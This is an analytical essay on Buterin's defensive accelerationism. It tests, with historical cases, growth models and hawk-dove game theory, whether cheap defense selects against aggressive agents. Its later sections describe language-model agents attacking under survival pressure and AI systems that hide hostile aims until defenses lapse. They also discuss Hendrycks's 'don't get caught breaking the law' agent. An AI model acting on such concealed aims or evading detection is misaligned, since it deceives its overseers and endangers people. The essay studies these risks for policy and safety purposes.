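# Defensive accelerationism as a program to shape selection among future agents

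## What defensive accelerationism proposes

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is a proposal to develop technologies that protect people faster than those that harm them, without concentrating power. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum (a blockchain, or shared record that many computers keep without a central operator), introduced the name in November 2023 in *My techno-optimism*. The essay is mostly about how to survive pandemics, hackers and advanced AI without building a state or company too powerful for anyone to resist. The proposal also suggests that if attacking others became difficult enough, the states, firms, groups and AI systems that live by it might, in the longer run, shrink relative to those that leave others alone.

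### A dispute about speed

Buterin was responding to *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) had published a month earlier. Andreessen described technology as the only perpetual source of growth and called for accelerationism, "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He argued that any slowing of AI causes deaths that AI would have prevented. 404 Media highlighted the passage in which he lists "existential risk", the "Precautionary Principle" and "trust and safety" among the names of a sixty-year campaign against technology. The d/acc research group, which studies Buterin's philosophy, regards the manifesto as a capstone of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement whose members want to speed up technological progress in general so that its benefits come sooner.

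Andreessen argued that markets and technology together make natural selection work on ideas, so that the most productive ones win. He also wrote that the ultimate moral defense of markets is that they divert people who would otherwise raise armies into productive work. On this view, a society dissuades would-be conquerors by offering them a better living. Buterin instead wants to make conquest itself harder.

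He agrees with much of the manifesto. He points to a chart of life expectancy over the past century, on which the two world wars are small dips in a large rise, and concludes that even a decade of delay would do great harm. But he does not think speed is enough. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels improved because decades of worry about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them. He does not believe the pursuit of profit alone would have led to either result. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he illustrated his position with a picture of a boy at a fork in the road. The boy cannot stand still because a bear is chasing him, and only one road leads anywhere good.

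Buterin thinks the choice of direction matters most for AI, where he fears two outcomes. A superintelligent AI might kill everyone, or people who want to prevent this might give control of AI to a small group, which could then use automated surveillance to hold power permanently. In the same month, the board of OpenAI had tried to dismiss the company's chief executive and at first refused to explain why. Buterin took this as a warning about plans that rely on a few people with great and opaque power. He also ran polls on three platforms, asking whether people would rather see a single body monopolize advanced AI with a decade's head start or see everyone wait ten years. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. Michael Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that people who follow a founder of a decentralized currency already tend to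 dislike central control, so the polls are poor evidence about anyone else.

### What the "d" stands for

The "d" stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential, and Buterin asks readers to start with defense. "Differential" comes from differential technology development, which means influencing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Sandbrink and others at Oxford set it out in a 2022 paper that Buterin refers readers to. Order can matter even if every technology arrives in the end. A fast method of making vaccines is much more useful if it exists before cheap tools for engineering viruses than if it arrives five years after them.

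Buterin describes d/acc as a rebranding of differential technology development with more weight on liberal and democratic values. This added weight rules out some policies that the original idea allows. A supporter of differential technology development could in principle welcome a world government that inspected every laboratory, since it might get the order of inventions right, but a supporter of d/acc could not.

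Buterin sorts defensive technologies into four domains. He first separates the world of atoms from the world of bits, then divides the world of atoms by scale.

At the large scale, he prioritizes resilient infrastructure over missile shields. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than the initial blast and radiation, so he counts tools that let people live without long supply chains as defense. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected during the Russian invasion.

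Biological defense operates at the small scale, and one of Buterin's examples is filtering indoor air. Filters remove airborne germs whether or not anyone has identified them. They also work without any effort from the people in the room, which appeals to Buterin because it reduces the need for mandates.

He divides defense in the world of bits by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. When they can agree easily, as with the theft of a digital wallet, he calls it cyber defense. One example is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. A person with a digital passport could use such a proof to show a website that she is a unique citizen of some country without showing which citizen she is. The website could then keep out floods of fake accounts without holding a list of names.

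He uses the term "information defense" for cases where people disagree about who the attacker is. One example is Community Notes, a feature of X (formerly Twitter) that lets users attach corrections to posts. Its algorithm displays notes that win approval from users across the political spectrum, rather than the most popular notes, so a faction cannot push its own corrections through by numbers alone.

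Buterin admits that these boundaries are blurry. He concedes that critics could accuse him of forcing some social tools into the category of defense, since software that helps a town find points of agreement doesn't protect it from any particular attacker. He also grants that some technologies serve both offense and defense, and Nielsen adds that many states with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive. A few doubtful cases may do little harm to a government funding program. They matter more for any claim that defense weakens aggressors, because a tool that serves attackers equally well gives peaceful agents no advantage over them.

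### The restatement of 2025

Buterin returned to the program in *d/acc* (January 2025). Its core proposal is to build technologies that shift the balance between offense and defense toward defense, without giving more power to central authorities. He argues that these two goals belong together because decentralized and democratic societies thrive when defense is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, his standard example. When defense is hard, he argues, the result tends to be a period of general war followed by rule by the strongest. He then explains each part of the program by describing what goes wrong when someone gives it up.

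Without defense, d/acc becomes a decentralized version of e/acc. Buterin grants that this may prevent dictatorship by whichever group one fears. But where attack is easy, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, and also of a strongman who offers protection and then takes power permanently, so power that starts out widely spread may not stay that way.

Giving up decentralization means seeking safety through central control. The extreme case Buterin cites is a hypothetical world in which everybody wears a tag that uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. He objects that central authorities are often the source of the danger, and cites Covid as evidence. Governments funded research on making viruses more dangerous, which he says may have started the pandemic, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease spreads through the air. The pandemic's origin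 is unsettled, so the second example supports his point better, though it shows an authority that was slow and mistaken rather than malicious.

Buterin objects to programs that leave out acceleration and try to slow down technology or the economy. He argues that they give up the benefits of technology and growth, and that restraint is unstable because, short of a totalitarian world, whoever "cheats" and finds a deniable way to keep advancing will get ahead. He allows that restraint has worked in some cases, such as nuclear non-proliferation, but he does not think it can work forever.

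This last argument could also be turned against d/acc. If cheats outcompete those who hold back, a group that quietly builds weapons might outcompete one that builds only defenses. Buterin needs defenses to win that contest on their merits, and he does ask for tools that are inherently better for building and protecting than for destroying. Whether enough such tools exist depends partly on nature, and Nielsen is doubtful. He worries about what he calls recipes for ruin, technologies that could end civilization and would be trivial to make, but that nobody makes today only because nobody knows how. He finds d/acc very sensible if the world contains no such recipes. If it does contain them, he thinks ignorance is probably the only workable protection, and d/acc offers no way to preserve it.

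The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They told him that his defenses would be welcome if strong AI were fifty years away, but that if it is three years away, with superintelligence three years later, speeding up good technologies is too slow and somebody must also slow down the bad ones. He conceded that in 2023 he had offered no specific strategy for this. In 2025 he proposed legal liability, mainly for those who use AI, and a mechanism for pausing industrial computing hardware as a fallback, but he called both stopgaps. He seems to have grown less hopeful about slowing AI since then. *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (Dobler, November 2026) reports that he considers a brake on AI futile and warns of safety for only a few.

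### From safety to selection

Three terms are needed to get from this program to a claim about which agents flourish.

The offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed, compared with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. If a burglar needs a thousand dollars of equipment to defeat a fifty-dollar lock, the balance favors defense. Buterin uses "attack" very broadly, for anything that goes against other people's interests and that they feel a need to react to, so a misleading post can count as well as an invasion.

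An aggressive agent is one that gains resources by taking them from others against their will. Examples include a ransomware gang and a state that annexes its neighbor's oilfields. A company that wins a rival's customers by offering a better product is not aggressive in this sense, however ruthless its managers are. Andreessen lists "aggression" among his values, but he seems to mean drive.

Selection happens when some kinds of agent gain share over others because they survive longer, grow faster or leave more copies. It can happen without any agent dying or changing its character. Suppose that peaceful and aggressive agents each start with half of the world's resources, and that the peaceful agents' resources grow by 3 percent a year while the aggressive agents' grow by 1 percent. After a century, the peaceful agents hold about 88 percent of the total, even though the aggressive agents have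 more than doubled their own resources.

Buterin's two essays are mainly about safety and the kinds of government that easy defense makes possible. They don't set out a theory of selection, so readers have to reconstruct one from scattered remarks. The most useful remark is about rule by the strongest. If only the strongest survive when defense is hard, then weaker and more peaceful agents should also survive when defense is easy, and their share should grow as long as they make good use of what they save on weapons and losses.

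Other remarks by Buterin point to a kind of selection that has little to do with attack. If one party cheats and keeps advancing while others hold back, the others fall behind without being robbed. In 2023 Buterin also wrote that, given any degree of competition, civilizations in which humans take a back seat to superintelligent machines would outperform those in which humans insist on control. Here too, the losers fall behind without being invaded. Nielsen thinks this claim needs more work and offers chess as a counterexample. Chess is very competitive and computers play it far better than people, yet they show no sign of taking over the world championship. The example is a little unfair, since people wrote the championship's rules and can keep machines out. But it shows that who wins depends on what the contest rewards, so an argument about selection has to specify the contest.

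With those remarks as material, the case that d/acc could lastingly favor non-aggressive agents needs five premises:

1. Cheap defense makes aggression unprofitable.
2. When aggression stops paying, the mix of agents changes, and aggressive agents do not simply behave well until their chance comes.
3. People can recognize defensive technologies in advance and can get them funded first.
4. The technologies work against real attackers and real diseases.
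5. The advantage lasts, even though attackers learn and tools spread.

The full conclusion depends on all five of these claims, but it is possible to accept some and reject others. An economist might find the reasoning about incentives sound and still doubt that any funder can pick the right projects. An engineer might be sure that air filters work without believing they affect the character of states.

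Even then, the argument would have a gap, because all five premises concern agents that take things from others. Much of what future agents might want, especially in space, belongs to nobody yet. Agents could compete to claim these resources first without attacking anyone, in what is called an expansion race. An agent could win such a race without meeting a defender, and easy defense would then help it keep everything it had claimed.

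## How cheaper defense could select against aggressive agents

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin bases his view of defense on geography, arguing that societies tend to be freer in places that are harder to invade. Geography makes a fairly good natural experiment because terrain such as the Alps does not result from its inhabitants' attitudes to war. But his examples mostly concern how people govern themselves. They provide more mixed evidence on whether aggressive societies lose ground when defense is easy.

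### Mountains, islands and grassland

Switzerland is Buterin's main example of a decentralized society helped by its terrain. Its provinces, called cantons, hold much of the power, citizens settle major questions by referendum, and many locals reportedly don't know who the president is. He credits the country's survival partly to good political strategy and partly to its mountains. His second example is Zomia, the highlands of mainland Southeast Asia and southern China, where many peoples lived outside the control of lowland kingdoms. The political scientist James C. Scott described them in *The Art of Not Being Governed*. For water as a barrier, Buterin draws on the historian Sarah Paine, who contrasts maritime powers with continental ones. His opposite example is the Eurasian steppe, open grassland that horsemen could cross quickly.

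He thinks Switzerland and the island states benefit from being easy for traders to enter but hard for armies to invade. Access for traders matters for selection because a barrier that also kept them out would leave peaceful societies safe but poor, and they might never outgrow other societies.

*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) offers some quantitative support for Buterin's claim that the strongest end up ruling when defense is difficult. The paper simulated warfare across Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE on a map of squares 100 kilometers wide. Every farming square began as an independent society. Squares beside the steppe also began with military technologies, which represented inventions such as chariots and cavalry, and these technologies then spread outward.

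Each society in the simulation could have "ultrasocial" traits, meaning customs and institutions that let very large numbers of strangers cooperate, such as trust beyond one's own ethnic group and government by professional officials. These traits take resources to maintain, so societies lost them much more easily than they gained them. War counteracted this loss, because societies with more land and more of these traits usually won, took over squares from their neighbors and sometimes imposed their own traits on the losers. Attacks on mountain squares were more likely to fail, and when they succeeded, the losers were less likely to adopt the conqueror's traits.

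With well-chosen settings, the simulation explained 65 percent of the variation in where large states had actually existed. Removing the spread of military technology reduced that figure to 16 percent. When the technology started in random places instead of beside the steppe, the simulation lost nearly all its predictive power. Removing the effect of mountains also made the simulation less accurate.

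This fits Buterin's claim that easy attack leads to domination by large powers, but it fits less well with his view that the steppe produced bad government. The large states grew up mainly on farmland near the steppe, in places like Mesopotamia and North China, and war favored those whose members cooperated well with each other. A society can be orderly and trusting at home and still attack its neighbors. Turchin and colleagues suggest that this selection for cooperation may help explain why countries with a long history of statehood tend to have better institutions and higher incomes today.

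The same theory also suggests a risk for d/acc. According to *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World* (2019), complex societies tend to lose their large-scale institutions when they face no outside competition. If war sustained those institutions, a world of easy defense might slowly lose them. But Turchin and colleagues assumed that war was the relevant kind of competition and modeled only that, while acknowledging that societies compete in many ways. Companies also need cooperation among strangers, and a badly run company can fail without any violence.

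### What else could explain the examples

Switzerland's history fits Buterin's account less neatly than its present government does. French armies occupied the country in 1798 despite the mountains, and the great powers of Europe recognized its neutrality in 1815 partly because a neutral Switzerland suited them. The Swiss were not always peaceful either. Bern conquered neighboring Vaud in 1536, and for centuries Swiss soldiers fought abroad for pay.

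Scott argues that many of Zomia's hill peoples descend from people who fled the taxes, forced labor and wars of the lowland states. If he is right, the hills attracted people who already wanted to avoid states. Such migration changes where different groups live without changing how many of each there are. The hills may still have caused some selection, since they sheltered groups that the lowland states would otherwise have absorbed, but they did not make those states less warlike.

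Barriers can also help a conqueror by trapping the people he defeats. According to circumscription theory, which the anthropologist Robert Carneiro proposed, early states arose where mountains, deserts or seas enclosed good farmland, because defeated people had nowhere to flee and had to submit. Zomia's refugees escaped because they had somewhere to go, but a barrier that keeps armies out is less useful to people trapped inside with one. Researchers are still studying Carneiro's theory, and *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of quantitative work on history, lists an attempt to test it against data from many cultures.

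Barriers also preserved many separate states in Europe, according to *Spread of the cycles*, a survey of feedback loops in human history. It contrasts Europe, where hills and rivers divide the productive land, with China, where a single rich farming region in the north made early unification easier. This supports Buterin's point about rule by the strongest. But the barriers did not bring peace, since Europe's states fought one another for much of their history.

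### Secure states that expanded

Scholars of international relations usually hold that water discourages expansion by making conquest difficult. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that when a barrier separates two states, each can have enough forces to defend itself without being able to attack the other. If every state were an island, all would be fairly secure.

Schuessler, Shifrinson and Blagden (2022), in *Revisiting Insularity and Expansion*, accept that water hinders conquest between great powers, but they argue that it also helps states that are secure at home expand in other ways. A state that spends less on guarding its territory can send more forces abroad. It also looks less threatening to distant countries than a powerful neighbor would, so fewer of them unite against it. Britain annexed Egypt before France could, and competed with France and Germany for colonies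 in Africa. Japan expanded across East Asia in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and fought a war with Russia. Since 1945, the United States has built spheres of influence, regions whose strategic affairs it dominates, in Western Europe, East Asia and the Middle East.

The American case is less damaging to Buterin's argument than the others, because many of America's allies wanted its protection. Schuessler and colleagues say that relatively little of the American expansion involved conquest, although the United States frequently coerced other major powers. The British and Japanese empires are much clearer examples of aggression by secure states. Aksum, an ancient power in the highlands of northern Ethiopia, may be a mountain example. *Cooperative Behavior in Pre-State Societies* (2025) recounts how it extended its influence across the Red Sea to part of present-day Yemen.

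Japan also shows how much geography leaves unexplained. During the Cold War it spent less on its military than it could have afforded, which the political scientist Jennifer Lind attributes partly to the safety of being an island. But Japan was also an island when it fought Russia. Schuessler and colleagues themselves say that being surrounded by water affects what a state can do if it already wants to expand, but does not explain why it wants to.

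The island empires are compatible with Jervis's argument because he was describing barriers that protect both sides. The sea made Britain hard to invade, but it did little to protect Egypt once Britain had the stronger navy. Schuessler and colleagues expect island powers to turn to military conquest where a region has no great power of its own. Defense that protects only the strong can therefore make it easier for them to attack the weak.

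For d/acc to work against aggression, its protections have to reach the people aggressors would otherwise attack. Buterin seems to recognize this. In *d/acc* he says he wants defense like that of Switzerland and Zomia, not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism. A castle protected its lord very well but did much less for peasants outside the walls, and it gave the lord a safe place to return to after raiding his neighbors.

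### A simple model

A small mathematical model can show when aggressive agents would lose ground. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose there are two kinds of agent, aggressive and peaceful, whose resources would grow at the same rate if nobody attacked. Once a year, each aggressor attacks an agent it meets at random. The attack uses up an amount *a* of the aggressor's resources, whether or not it works. With probability *p*, it succeeds and transfers *V* from the victim to the aggressor. Peaceful agents never attack, but each spends *d* a year on defense.

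*V*, *a* and *d* are all in percentage points of annual growth. If *V* is 10, a successful attack adds ten points to the attacker's growth that year and takes ten points from the victim's.

Let *x* be the aggressors' share of all resources, and let *g* be the growth that everyone would have in a world without attacks or defenses. The average agent suffers *x* attacks a year, because there are *x* aggressors for every agent and each attacks once. It therefore loses *xpV* on average. This gives:

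- growth of aggressors = *g* + *pV* − *a* − *xpV*
- growth of peaceful agents = *g* − *d* − *xpV*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the aggressors' growth advantage, *s*:

*s* = *pV* − *a* + *d*

The losses from being attacked cancel out because aggressors are as likely to rob each other as anyone else. The formula also holds if aggressors, who buy no defenses, are easier to rob than peaceful agents. When one aggressor robs another, the resources stay within the group, so only the success rate against peaceful agents matters. As with the castles and the island empires, the outcome depends on how well the potential victims can defend themselves.

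To see how *s* affects the aggressors' share, divide their total resources by those of the peaceful agents. This ratio is the odds. If aggressors grow *s* percentage points faster, the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, rises by *s*/100 each year. So a lead of three points adds 0.03 a year. When both groups start with half of the resources, the log-odds start at zero, and after *t* years the aggressors' share is:

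*x* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*st*/100))

Let *V* be 10 and *a* be 2, and suppose that defense uses no resources. If half of all attacks succeed, aggressors gain an expected 5 points from attacking and give up 2 to do it, so they grow 3 points a year faster than non-aggressors. After a century they hold about 95 percent of all resources. If only one attack in ten succeeds, they grow 1 point a year slower and end up with about 27 percent.

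| Chance of success, *p* | Cost of defense, *d* | Aggressors' advantage, *s* | Aggressors' share after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | +3 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.15 | 0 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 0.15 | 1 | +0.5 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 0 | −1 | 27% |

The table also shows why defense must be cheap as well as effective. When 15 percent of attacks succeed and defense is free, aggressors do half a point worse than peaceful agents each year, so they decline. If peaceful agents have to spend 1 point a year on the same protection, aggressors do half a point better. Attacks still lose points on average, but aggressors lose less by attacking than peaceful agents lose to attacks and defense combined.

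Aggressors lose share only when:

*pV* + *d* < *a*

Aggressors lose share only if the expected gain from an attack plus the victims' spending on defense is less than the attacker's costs. In this example, the break-even success rate is 20 percent when defense is free, 10 percent when it costs 1 point, and zero when it costs 2. If defense costs more than 2 points, aggressors gain share even if every attack fails. For example, a scammer who spends almost nothing on sending messages can gain on targets who spend heavily on filters and staff training, even without fooling anyone.

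This weakens the argument from geography. The Swiss had to pay for soldiers and forts, but they got the Alps for free. Defenders have to design, buy and maintain technology, so a device that stops attacks as well as a mountain does might still leave its owners worse off. The outcome also depends on who pays. If a tax funds the defenses and falls equally on both kinds of agent, *d* drops out of the formula, and a success rate of 15 percent is again low enough for aggressors to decline.

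Even when selection favors peaceful agents, it can be slow. If aggressors grow 1 percentage point a year more slowly than peaceful agents, they need almost 300 years to fall from half of all resources to 5 percent. If defense were perfect and used no resources, aggressors would still hold about 12 percent after a century, because their only disadvantage would be the 2 percentage points of growth they lose each year to failed attacks. Agents that attack only when they expect to gain from it would avoid that loss, and their share would not shrink. For selection to have a lasting effect, peaceful agents therefore need either a persistent advantage or a larger growth advantage than these numbers assume.

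### Hawks, doves and retaliators

In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) studied a similar question about animals, asking why fights within a species so rarely cause serious injury. In many snake species, for example, males wrestle without using their fangs. Biologists usually explained this restraint by its benefit to the species. Maynard Smith and Price asked whether it could also benefit the individual.

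They looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, which is roughly a way of behaving that no rare alternative can outperform once most of a population has adopted it. The best-known version of their idea is the hawk-dove game, which Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) set out in a simple form in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*. Two animals compete for something worth *V*. A hawk fights until it is injured or its opponent retreats. A dove only makes a display, and retreats if its opponent fights. An injured animal loses *D*.

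A hawk that meets a dove takes the prize, worth *V*, and the dove gets nothing. Two doves get *V*/2 each on average. Two hawks get (*V* − *D*)/2 each on average, because one wins the prize and the other suffers an injury, which does damage *D*. If *V* is greater than *D*, everyone ends up fighting. If *D* is greater, hawks and doves do equally well when the proportion of hawks is *V*/*D*. With a prize of 10 and damage of 40, 25 percent of the population would be hawks. Raising the damage to 100 would reduce that to 10 percent.

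In this game hawks never disappear, whereas in the simpler model one type keeps gaining on the other. Hawks do badly when they are common because they injure each other, but as they become rare they meet mostly doves and do well again. Making fights more painful reduces the number of hawks, but a few can always live off doves, which give up without resistance.

Maynard Smith and Price's original 1973 study included animals that could defend themselves. It compared five strategies by simulating 2,000 contests for each pairing. A "Mouse" fled from any dangerous attack, and a "Hawk" always attacked dangerously. A "Bully" attacked but backed down if its opponent kept fighting back. A "Retaliator" began harmlessly and fought back if attacked. A "Prober-Retaliator" behaved similarly but occasionally attacked to see whether its opponent would resist. Winning added 60 points, a serious injury subtracted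 100, and each dangerous move had a 10 percent chance of causing a serious injury.

Hawks earned an average of 80 points per contest against Mice but lost an average of 18.1 against Retaliators, who earned 29 against each other. So Hawks could not take over a population of Retaliators. They could not hold on to a population of their own either, since a Hawk lost 19.5 points per contest against other Hawks, while a Mouse gained 19.5 against them by running away. This supports the first premise of the case for d/acc, that an aggressor can do worse than peaceful agents when its victims can resist.

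But peaceful agents may stop defending themselves. Among Retaliators, a Mouse scored the same as a Retaliator because nobody attacked either. Mice could therefore become more common by chance. Once they made up more than 7 percent of the population, Prober-Retaliators did better than Retaliators, because there were now enough easy victims to make their occasional attacks worthwhile. Outside the simulation, resistance usually takes resources even in peacetime, so agents who skip it would do better than those who maintain it. Successful defense can thus remove the incentive to maintain it, which makes attacks worthwhile again.

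Which stable outcome a population reaches also depends on its starting mix of strategies. Maynard Smith and Parker report a correction by Gale and Eaves (1975), who found that the same set of strategies has a second stable outcome, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies. A world already full of aggressors might therefore stay that way, even under conditions that would keep a peaceful world peaceful.

More dangerous weapons do not necessarily favor defense. When the chance of serious injury from one dangerous move rises from 10 to 90 percent, Hawk becomes stable, because whoever strikes first will probably win before the victim can respond. Hawk also does best when retreating is as harmful as being injured, as it might be for an animal with only one chance in its life to mate. A government that expects to be destroyed if it backs down is in a similar position, and better defenses among its neighbors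 might not deter it.

Defense can also work by making ownership clear. When *D* is larger than *V* and both animals know which of them found the resource first, Maynard Smith and Parker show that "fight if you are the owner, retreat if you are the newcomer" is stable even if owners are no stronger than newcomers. The opposite rule, under which owners always give way, is also stable, but they suggest reasons why rules that go against the contestants' real interests or strengths are unlikely in nature. Serious fights return when the animals have poor information about their differences. A reliable land register might therefore prevent some conflicts that a higher wall would only make more expensive.

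### What the simple model leaves out

Aggressors in the simple model fight alone and attack anyone they meet, but real aggressors often form alliances and spare their friends. Suppose one attack in ten succeeds, defense is free and each side has half of the resources. If aggressors rob only peaceful agents, each peaceful agent suffers one attack a year instead of one every two years, and loses 1 point instead of half a point. Aggressors also lose 1 point on average, so they are no longer at a disadvantage. If they had more than half of the resources, they would gain share. Peaceful agents can also form alliances, and sharing the burden of defense would lower *d*. But evidence from island powers suggests that others do not always unite against an expanding state, especially one that seems far away.

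The model also has no retaliation, which can deter attacks that defenses fail to stop. Suppose that half of all attacks succeed, as in the case where aggressors reached 95 percent, and that every peaceful victim retaliates, which takes 4 points from the attacker and 1 from the victim. When aggressors are very rare, they grow 1 point a year slower than peaceful agents, because nearly everyone they attack retaliates. As they become more common, they meet fewer retaliators, and each retaliator has more attacks to answer. Aggressors therefore decline if they hold less than 20 percent of all resources and take over if they hold more. Retaliation could keep a mostly peaceful world peaceful but would fail in a world that starts with equal shares.

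The simple model also leaves out the effect of size, so an agent that has won a hundred times is no more likely to win its next fight. *A Life-Cycle Model of Human Social Groups Produces a U-Shaped Distribution* describes a simulation in which groups that merged soon dominated the rest, mainly by outnumbering them in war. In that simulation, the chance of victory rose in proportion to a group's size. The paper predicts that domination would come even faster if strength rose with the square of size, which it describes as more realistic for modern warfare. Under either rule, *p* would increase as an aggressor grew. A defense that stops small raiders might then fail against a conqueror who has already absorbed several neighbors, so it would have to work early or be strong enough to protect small agents from large ones.

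Finally, some attackers want to destroy things rather than take them. In the model, *V* is zero for these attackers, so they lose 2 points a year relative to peaceful agents when defense is free. If they start with 1 percent of all resources, their share falls to about 0.14 percent after a century. But selection works through many rounds of gains and losses, and if any of these attackers could release a deadly engineered virus, a single successful attack could kill much of the population before growth rates made any difference.

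## Whether selection changes values or only behavior

A conditional aggressor is an agent that attacks only when attacking benefits it and otherwise behaves peacefully, like a burglar who passes by houses with alarms. The case for d/acc depends on the mix of agents changing when aggression stops benefiting the aggressor. If most aggressors are conditional, making defense easy could produce a peaceful world with as many potential attackers as before.

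### Aggressors that wait

In the growth model used earlier, an attack uses up 2 points of annual growth and takes 10 if it succeeds, so attacking pays only when more than one attack in five succeeds. Suppose defense uses no resources and lowers the success rate to one in ten. A reckless aggressor keeps attacking and grows 1 point a year more slowly than a peaceful agent. A conditional aggressor stops attacking and grows as fast as a peaceful agent, so selection doesn't favor either of them over the other.

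If peaceful agents, conditional aggressors and reckless aggressors each start with a third of all resources, after a century the reckless aggressors hold about 16 percent and the other two groups about 42 percent each. Defense that takes few resources has roughly halved the share held by aggressors who misjudge their chances. Most of what aggressors still hold belongs to the conditional ones, who are the most likely to notice when defenses weaken.

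Conditional aggressors lose ground if staying ready to attack slows their growth. A state that wants to be able to invade an island needs landing craft and trained crews, which do little to protect its own coast. If this readiness lowers annual growth by half a percentage point, conditional aggressors who start with half of all resources fall to 38 percent after one century and 18 percent after three. But some abilities are useful for both attack and defense. A programmer who is good at finding software flaws can repair them or exploit them, so a group of such programmers can remain dangerous with almost no loss of growth. The same is probably true of a generally capable AI system.

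Lapses in defense can cancel this disadvantage. Suppose that in some years half of all attacks succeed, so that attacking yields a net 3 points. If readiness takes half a point a year, conditional aggressors gain share overall when such lapses happen more often than one year in six. If it takes a tenth of a point, the threshold is one year in thirty, and if it takes nothing, any lapse puts them ahead.

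Many people seem to be conditional aggressors. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm points out that societies have punished predatory behavior for thousands of generations without eliminating it, partly because people with predatory tendencies restrain themselves when they expect punishment. They then pass those tendencies on to their children.

AI systems can also change their behavior without any change in the underlying model. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes simulated worlds inhabited by language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The models received no instructions about how to behave. When they had to compete to survive, 9 to 14 percent of their actions were attacks, even under moderate pressure. When all of them survived but only some could reproduce, they stopped attacking entirely. The models had learned from human writing, so they may have been imitating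 human courtship rather than working out what would benefit them. Either way, their peaceful behavior in one world was a poor guide to their behavior in the other.

### Patience in place of peaceful values

Participants in online forums about AI have offered a more general account of why selection might not change values. They argue that an agent can survive competition in two ways. It can have values that suit its surroundings, such as a love of hard work where hard work is rewarded. Or it can have almost any values, along with enough foresight to do what competition requires now and pursue its real aims later. The more foresight an agent has, the less its values need to suit its surroundings. Agents with poorly suited values and too little foresight lose out.

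Suppose two rulers both enjoy conquest for its own sake. One raids his neighbors every year despite their strong defenses and loses 1 percentage point of growth each year. The other waits. After a century, the patient ruler has about 2.7 times the resources of the impatient one, and he can use all of them if his neighbors' defenses fail. Strong defenses have selected for patience, which makes the remaining hostile ruler more dangerous.

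By the same reasoning, an AI system that cares a little about people could compete as hard as its rivals and be generous later, so caring need not put it at a disadvantage in the meantime. People who make this argument expect, tentatively, that early AI systems will be about as shortsighted and inconsistent as humans. Selection would then act mostly on values at first, and mostly on strategy once patient planners exist. If they are right, defense that takes few resources has its best chance of changing AI systems' values early on.

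Some people go further and expect that every sufficiently farsighted agent would adopt the same winning strategies, whatever it wanted. Competition would then no longer favor any set of aims over another, and the mix of aims would stay as it was when such agents took over.

Skeptics reply that this assumes an agent can guarantee, without any effort, that its successors will share its aims. An agent that has to check every copy and upgrade will expand more slowly than one that is happy to see any successor prosper. They compare such successors to colonies that broke away from their founding countries. Some of these colonies became very powerful, which increased the influence of the founding countries' cultures even though their governments had lost control.

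Those who think goals can be separated from the rest of an AI system answer that the system could keep its goals in one component and leave that component alone while improving the others. Skeptics doubt this because today's systems are not divided so neatly, and a component labeled "goals" might have different effects once everything around it had changed. The skeptics seem to have the better argument for systems like today's. But the pressure they describe favors agents that tolerate change in their successors, and such agents could be peaceful or hostile.

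Imperfect inheritance makes waiting harder for a conditional aggressor, since its hostile aims have to survive every redesign until an opportunity comes, but it can also turn peaceful agents into conditional aggressors. Suppose that each year 1 percent of conditional aggressors become truly peaceful and 0.25 percent of peaceful agents become conditional aggressors. If both kinds grow equally fast, the aggressors' share eventually settles at 20 percent, whatever it was at the start. Defense affects neither rate directly. For AI systems, both rates depend largely on who designs the next generation and what those designers look for.

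### Hendrycks's argument for selfish machines

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection would probably make the most influential AI systems selfish. By "selfish" he means behavior that helps an agent spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this.

Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. He expects AI systems to meet all three because customers will want different systems for different jobs, developers will base new systems on old ones, and the most effective designs will attract the most users and imitators.

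Hendrycks's next premise is that natural selection usually produces selfishness. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because the mothers are then ready to mate again sooner. Animals help one another mostly when they are related or can expect something in return. He argues that neither condition would protect people from advanced AI, which would not be related to us and would eventually need little from us.

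The final premise is that competition between companies and between armed forces will undermine any human efforts to select better systems. Hendrycks compares an AI agent with the rule "don't break the law" to one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent has more options and will generally outperform the first, so a company that insists on the stricter rule risks losing to one that does not.

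The second agent is a conditional aggressor, so where detection is reliable and penalties are high, it behaves just like the law-abiding one and loses its advantage. Hendrycks recommends using AI to improve computer security, partly because this would make aggression less worthwhile. His argument therefore gives supporters of d/acc a reason to restrain such agents, but little reason to expect them to become less selfish.

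His idea of selfishness is also broader than aggression and includes behavior that better defenses would not prevent. In his view, an AI system that takes over a person's job is often behaving selfishly, even though nobody has robbed the worker.

### Breeding instead of natural selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection, using a minimal definition to show that selection will happen and then predicting results typical only of blind selection, in which nobody chooses the winners.

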